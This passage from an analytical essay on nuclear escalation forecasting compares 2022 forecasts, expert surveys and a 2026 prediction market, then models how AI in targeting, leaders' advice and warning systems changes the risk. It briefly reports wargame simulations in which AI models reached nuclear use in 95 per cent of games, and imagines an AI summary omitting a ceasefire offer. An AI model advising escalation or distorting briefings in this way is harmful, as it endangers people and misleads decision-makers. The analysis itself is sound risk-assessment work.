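Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) calls the present-day relevance of the 1945 atomic bombings highly questionable, partly because Japan didn't know that nuclear weapons existed, so the threat of them could not coerce it. Counting 1945 as one case of use alongside the 20 crises without use would raise the estimate from Laplace's rule to 8.7 per cent, nearly double the earlier figure.

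### The forecasts of 2022

Forecasters can consider details that a count of crises leaves out. In early October 2022, when Russian forces were losing ground in Ukraine, seven members of Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong competition record, estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon there. Their combined estimate was 5.3 per cent for the next month and 16 per cent for the next year (Samotsvety, 2022). Individual estimates ranged from 0.1 to 27 per cent for the month and from 0.5 to 42 per cent for the year. One forecaster mentioned a rule of thumb against going below 5 per cent when a decision depends on one person, because outsiders know too little about that person's constraints and incentives.

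Five days later the physicist Max Tegmark published a more alarming estimate. Tegmark (2022), in *Why I think there’s a one-in-six chance of an imminent global nuclear war*, multiplied three probabilities:

- 30 per cent that Russia would use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine
- 80 per cent that NATO would respond with a conventional attack on Russia
- 70 per cent that this would lead to all-out nuclear war

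The product is 16.8 per cent. Tegmark's argument for the 30 per cent resembles gambling for resurrection. He thought that if Putin accepted complete defeat, he would almost certainly lose power and end up in prison or dead. Readers objected that Saddam Hussein had stayed in power after his army was driven out of Kuwait in 1991. One guessed that Putin's risk of losing power would be 20 per cent if he withdrew and 50 per cent if he tried to start a nuclear war with NATO. Tegmark agreed that the Gulf War was an important counterexample and said he would consider lowering his figure.

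The two forecasts differ mainly on what would follow a first strike. Tegmark's 30 per cent estimate for the strike itself is less than twice Samotsvety's figure for the year, though he set no deadline. But he gave a strike in Ukraine a 56 per cent chance of leading to all-out war (80 per cent of 70 per cent), whereas Samotsvety gave only a 9.6 per cent chance that nuclear conflict would spread beyond Ukraine at all within a year of such a strike. There are no historical cases that could settle the disagreement.

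Russia did not use a nuclear weapon, but that outcome is only about 1.4 times as likely under a 5 per cent forecast as under a 30 per cent one, so it is weak evidence for the lower forecast. A forecast can also change what happens. The Carnegie Endowment notes that the American intelligence estimate about Kherson apparently prompted a diplomatic campaign to warn Moscow. If the warnings worked, the estimate may have looked too high afterwards because officials acted on it.

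Breaking a forecast into steps can introduce errors. Samotsvety calculated about a 0.02 per cent chance that a nuclear weapon would hit London. It multiplied the chance of nuclear use in Ukraine, the chance of a wider nuclear conflict within a month of that, and the chance of a strike on London within a month of the conflict spreading. When the same people were asked directly about London being hit in October, their combined answer was 0.066 per cent, more than three times as high even though the question covered a shorter period.

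Individual estimates can differ far more than that. Sempere (2022) describes eight forecasters' March estimates of the risk of death in the next month from a nuclear explosion in London. The highest was about four million times the lowest.

The Carnegie Endowment then tested whether specialists do better. In three workshops in 2024, 36 participants, including nuclear experts, country specialists and forecasters, considered imaginary crises set in 2029 between the United States and China, Russia or North Korea. Each crisis began with 25 deaths. Participants estimated the chance of moving from each threshold to the next: a further 100 deaths, a nuclear alert by the adversary, its use of a nuclear weapon in the region, American nuclear use, and a nuclear attack on an American state.

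In one crisis with China, participants' estimates of the chance of reaching the last threshold differed by twenty orders of magnitude. Much smaller disagreements about each step can produce a huge gap. Someone who gives each of the five steps a 10 per cent chance gets one in 100,000 for the whole sequence, while someone who gives each 1 per cent gets one in 10 billion. Most individual answers implied that one route to all-out war was much likelier than the rest, but the group named between five and eight different routes for each crisis. Subject experts and professional forecasters did not differ consistently.

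### Longer forecasts and the war with Iran

The largest survey of nuclear experts so far, by Williams and colleagues for the Forecasting Research Institute, covered a longer period and a much worse event. Between March and May 2024, respondents estimated the probability that, by 2045, incidents involving nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within five years. The median answer was 5 per cent among 110 experts, 1 per cent among 41 superforecasters (people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments) and 10 per cent among a separate sample of 401 members of the American public. The middle half of the experts' answers ranged from 1 to 18.5 per cent.

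One tactical strike on an army would not kill 10 million people. The survey also asked about any nuclear explosion before 2030 other than a test, and separated the possible causes.

| Cause of the explosion | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| A deliberate attack based on accurate information | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| An attack by leaders who wrongly believe they are under attack | 1.3% | 0.1% |
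| An accident, with no order from leaders | 1.0% | 0.05% |

Experts thought a launch on a false alarm was at least as likely as a deliberate attack, whereas superforecasters thought it was a fifth as likely. *Russia-Ukraine Conflict* reports results from an earlier project that match the experts' view, with an accident or false alarm as the most likely route to a full-scale nuclear war and a 0.35 per cent risk of one beginning in 2022. The disagreement affects estimates of how much AI could change the risk, because better or worse warning software matters more if false alarms cause much of it.

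Experts have also given high estimates in the past. In a 2005 survey that Williams and colleagues cite, 79 specialists gave a median estimate of a 20 per cent chance of a nuclear attack within ten years. No attack occurred, which was the more likely outcome even by that estimate.

The most prominent estimate for the war with Iran came from bettors on Polymarket. On 3 March 2026, three days after the American and Israeli attack began, the site advertised a 22 per cent chance that a nuclear weapon would be detonated that year. Futurism's *Polymarket Quietly Takes Down Bet On Nuclear Detonation* reports that daily trading had risen from about $10,000 to almost $244,000 since the previous Friday. The site withdrew the bet by the next morning, amid criticism that such markets let people with inside information profit from war, according to The Block's *Polymarket removes nuclear detonation market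 after backlash* (2026).

The 22 per cent is weak evidence about an attack on Iran. The bet, as reported, concerned any detonation anywhere, which might include a test. The price also came from a small market in a week of record gambling on the war, when analysts were flagging suspicious trades (Bloomberg Government, *Polymarket Geopolitics Wagers Reach Record as Iran War Escalates*, 2026). Nobody had used a nuclear weapon in the war by late November, which was the likely outcome even if the 22 per cent forecast was right.

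Gary Samore's judgment that an American nuclear strike was "extremely unlikely" is better informed, but it is hard to compare with a number because people understand such phrases very differently. In a 2018 survey cited by Williams and colleagues, readers took "a real possibility" to mean anything from 20 to 80 per cent.

### Adding AI to the estimate

We can write the risk that a regional war turns nuclear as h × q, where h is the chance that the war leads a leader to seriously consider ordering a nuclear strike, and q is the chance that he then orders one. If h is 5 per cent and q is 10 per cent, the risk per war is 0.5 per cent. All values in this calculation are illustrative.

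AI in conventional warfare mainly affects h. It could raise h by helping an army destroy dual-purpose launchers faster, or lower it by helping the army avoid them. AI that drafts options or summarises intelligence for a leader mainly affects q. If AI multiplies h by 1.5 and q by 1.2, the risk becomes 0.075 × 0.12, or 0.9 per cent. Because the two effects multiply, this is 1.8 times the original risk.

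A launch on a false alarm needs a separate term, because a leader may be nowhere near a nuclear decision until the warning arrives. If f is the chance of such a launch during the war, the total risk is approximately:

h × q + f

| Assumed effect of AI | h | q | f | Risk per war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 10% | 0.1% | 0.60% |
| Faster war, worse advice, more believable false alarms | 7.5% | 12% | 0.2% | 1.10% |
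| Faster war, but better warning | 7.5% | 10% | 0.05% | 0.80% |
| Fewer dangerous strikes, better advice and better warning | 4% | 9% | 0.05% | 0.41% |

With faster war but better warning, AI halves the risk of a false alarm but still makes nuclear use more likely overall. If f were larger, AI could make nuclear use less likely. For example, if false alarms caused 1 per cent of wars to turn nuclear before AI, the total would fall from 1.5 to 1.25 per cent. Two people who agree about AI's effects could therefore disagree about whether it reduces the overall risk, because they start from different estimates of f.

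The multipliers for h and q may also depend on each other. If 50 of 1,000 wars would lead to a nuclear decision without AI, with a 10 per cent chance of use in each, the expected number of wars with nuclear use is 5. If AI brings another 25 leaders in less desperate positions to such a decision, each with a 4 per cent chance of using the weapon, the expected number rises to 6. Multiplying h by 1.5 and leaving q unchanged would have given 7.5. An estimate of AI's effect on h therefore has to consider what kind of crisis AI would add.

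Even a low risk of nuclear use adds up over time, as Open Nuclear Network's *Atomic Horizons* points out. A risk of 0.5 per cent per war comes to about 9.5 per cent over 20 wars, and a risk of 0.9 per cent comes to about 16.5 per cent. If governments also start more wars because they expect AI to help them win quickly, the total will rise further.

### Would the weapon have been used without the AI?

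Nuclear use is AI-assisted if it would not have happened without the AI. Suppose a leader who is losing a war reads an AI summary and orders a nuclear strike. The AI made no difference if his staff would have written much the same summary and he would have given the same order. But the strike was AI-assisted if the AI left out a ceasefire offer that his staff would have included and that would have persuaded him to wait.

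An estimate of AI's effect should compare the software with what people would have used without it, which is usually slower work by people who also make mistakes. With the Chinese ship, an analyst without a chatbot might also have misread the cargo, but probably wouldn't have come up with the same nuclear claim.

Comparing wars fought with and without AI does not by itself isolate AI's effect on the risk of nuclear use. Governments that expect a dangerous war may buy military AI sooner, so their wars could be riskier whatever the software does. Williams and colleagues dealt with a similar problem when they asked respondents about policies, since an arms control agreement might reduce risk but might also be a sign that relations had already improved. They told respondents to count only what the policy itself would cause.

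We can apply the test numerically to wars in general. If AI raises the risk per war from 0.5 to 0.9 per cent, at least 0.4 percentage points of that 0.9 come from strikes that would not have happened without AI. A nuclear strike about which we knew nothing else would therefore have at least a 44 per cent chance of being one of these. The share would be higher if AI also prevented some strikes, because it would then have caused more of those that still happened. Prevented strikes are much harder to count, since a false alarm that software removes may leave no record.

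### What could inform the multipliers

One question in the 2024 survey comes close to measuring AI's effect on nuclear risk. Williams and colleagues asked how the risk of a nuclear catastrophe would change if the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France jointly assessed the risks of AI in nuclear command and agreed to stop using high-risk AI models there. The median expert thought the risk would fall by 20 per cent, and the median superforecaster by 7 per cent. These answers imply that the risk without the policy is 1.25 times the risk with it by the experts' estimate, and about 1.08 times by the superforecasters'.

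Neither figure can substitute for the multipliers on h, q or f. The question combined the ban with a joint assessment that might reduce risk by itself. It also left out India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea, as well as AI in conventional targeting, the use with the most evidence behind it.

Researchers could learn more about h from nuclear alerts. The Carnegie Endowment points out that alerts are better understood than later steps because governments have alerted their forces several times. Alerts may also come early, as the workshop estimates implied a 40 to 45 per cent chance that an adversary's alert would come before 100 people had died. Researchers could study whether governments disperse or alert their nuclear forces sooner when an enemy uses AI targeting, though they would have to allow for how badly each war was going. Armed forces could also count how many AI-proposed targets turned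 out to serve nuclear forces, and how many of those their officers caught in time.

To estimate how new warning software would change f, a government could run it beside the old system for several years without connecting it to any alarm. If the old system produced 20 false alarms and the new one 5, false alarms would have fallen by three quarters. But f might not fall by as much, because leaders might be readier to believe the alarms that remained. The government would have to use exercises to measure that effect.

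Outsiders also need to know where states use AI. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (2024) says the first step is to understand when and how governments may add AI to nuclear command. The institute works with professional forecasters from the site Metaculus to judge which confidence-building measures might succeed.

The simulations produce precise percentages, but these are a poor guide to q. Payne's models reached nuclear use in 95 per cent of games, so with h at 5 per cent the risk per war would be 4.75 per cent. On the benchmark, every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its answers, which would put the risk below 0.1 per cent. The choice of test alone would change the estimate almost fiftyfold. Payne's games also began in a nuclear crisis, so they cannot be used to estimate h. And q describes a human leader, who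 may ignore the model's advice or never see it. Randomised exercises with human teams would be a better guide to AI's effect on q.

There will not be enough real wars to measure AI's effect. Researchers would need nearly 7,000 wars with AI and as many without to have an 80 per cent chance of telling a risk of 0.5 per cent from one of 0.9 per cent. But people who disagree about the overall danger can still agree about where to reduce it. The Carnegie Endowment calculated which steps in a crisis offered the largest reduction in risk for a given effort, and the rankings were fairly similar across the three workshops, although the probability estimates differed vastly. Similarly, if AI multiplies h by 1.5, removing that effect would cut the h × q part of the risk by a third, whether someone thinks one war in 20 or one in 2,000 leads to a nuclear decision.
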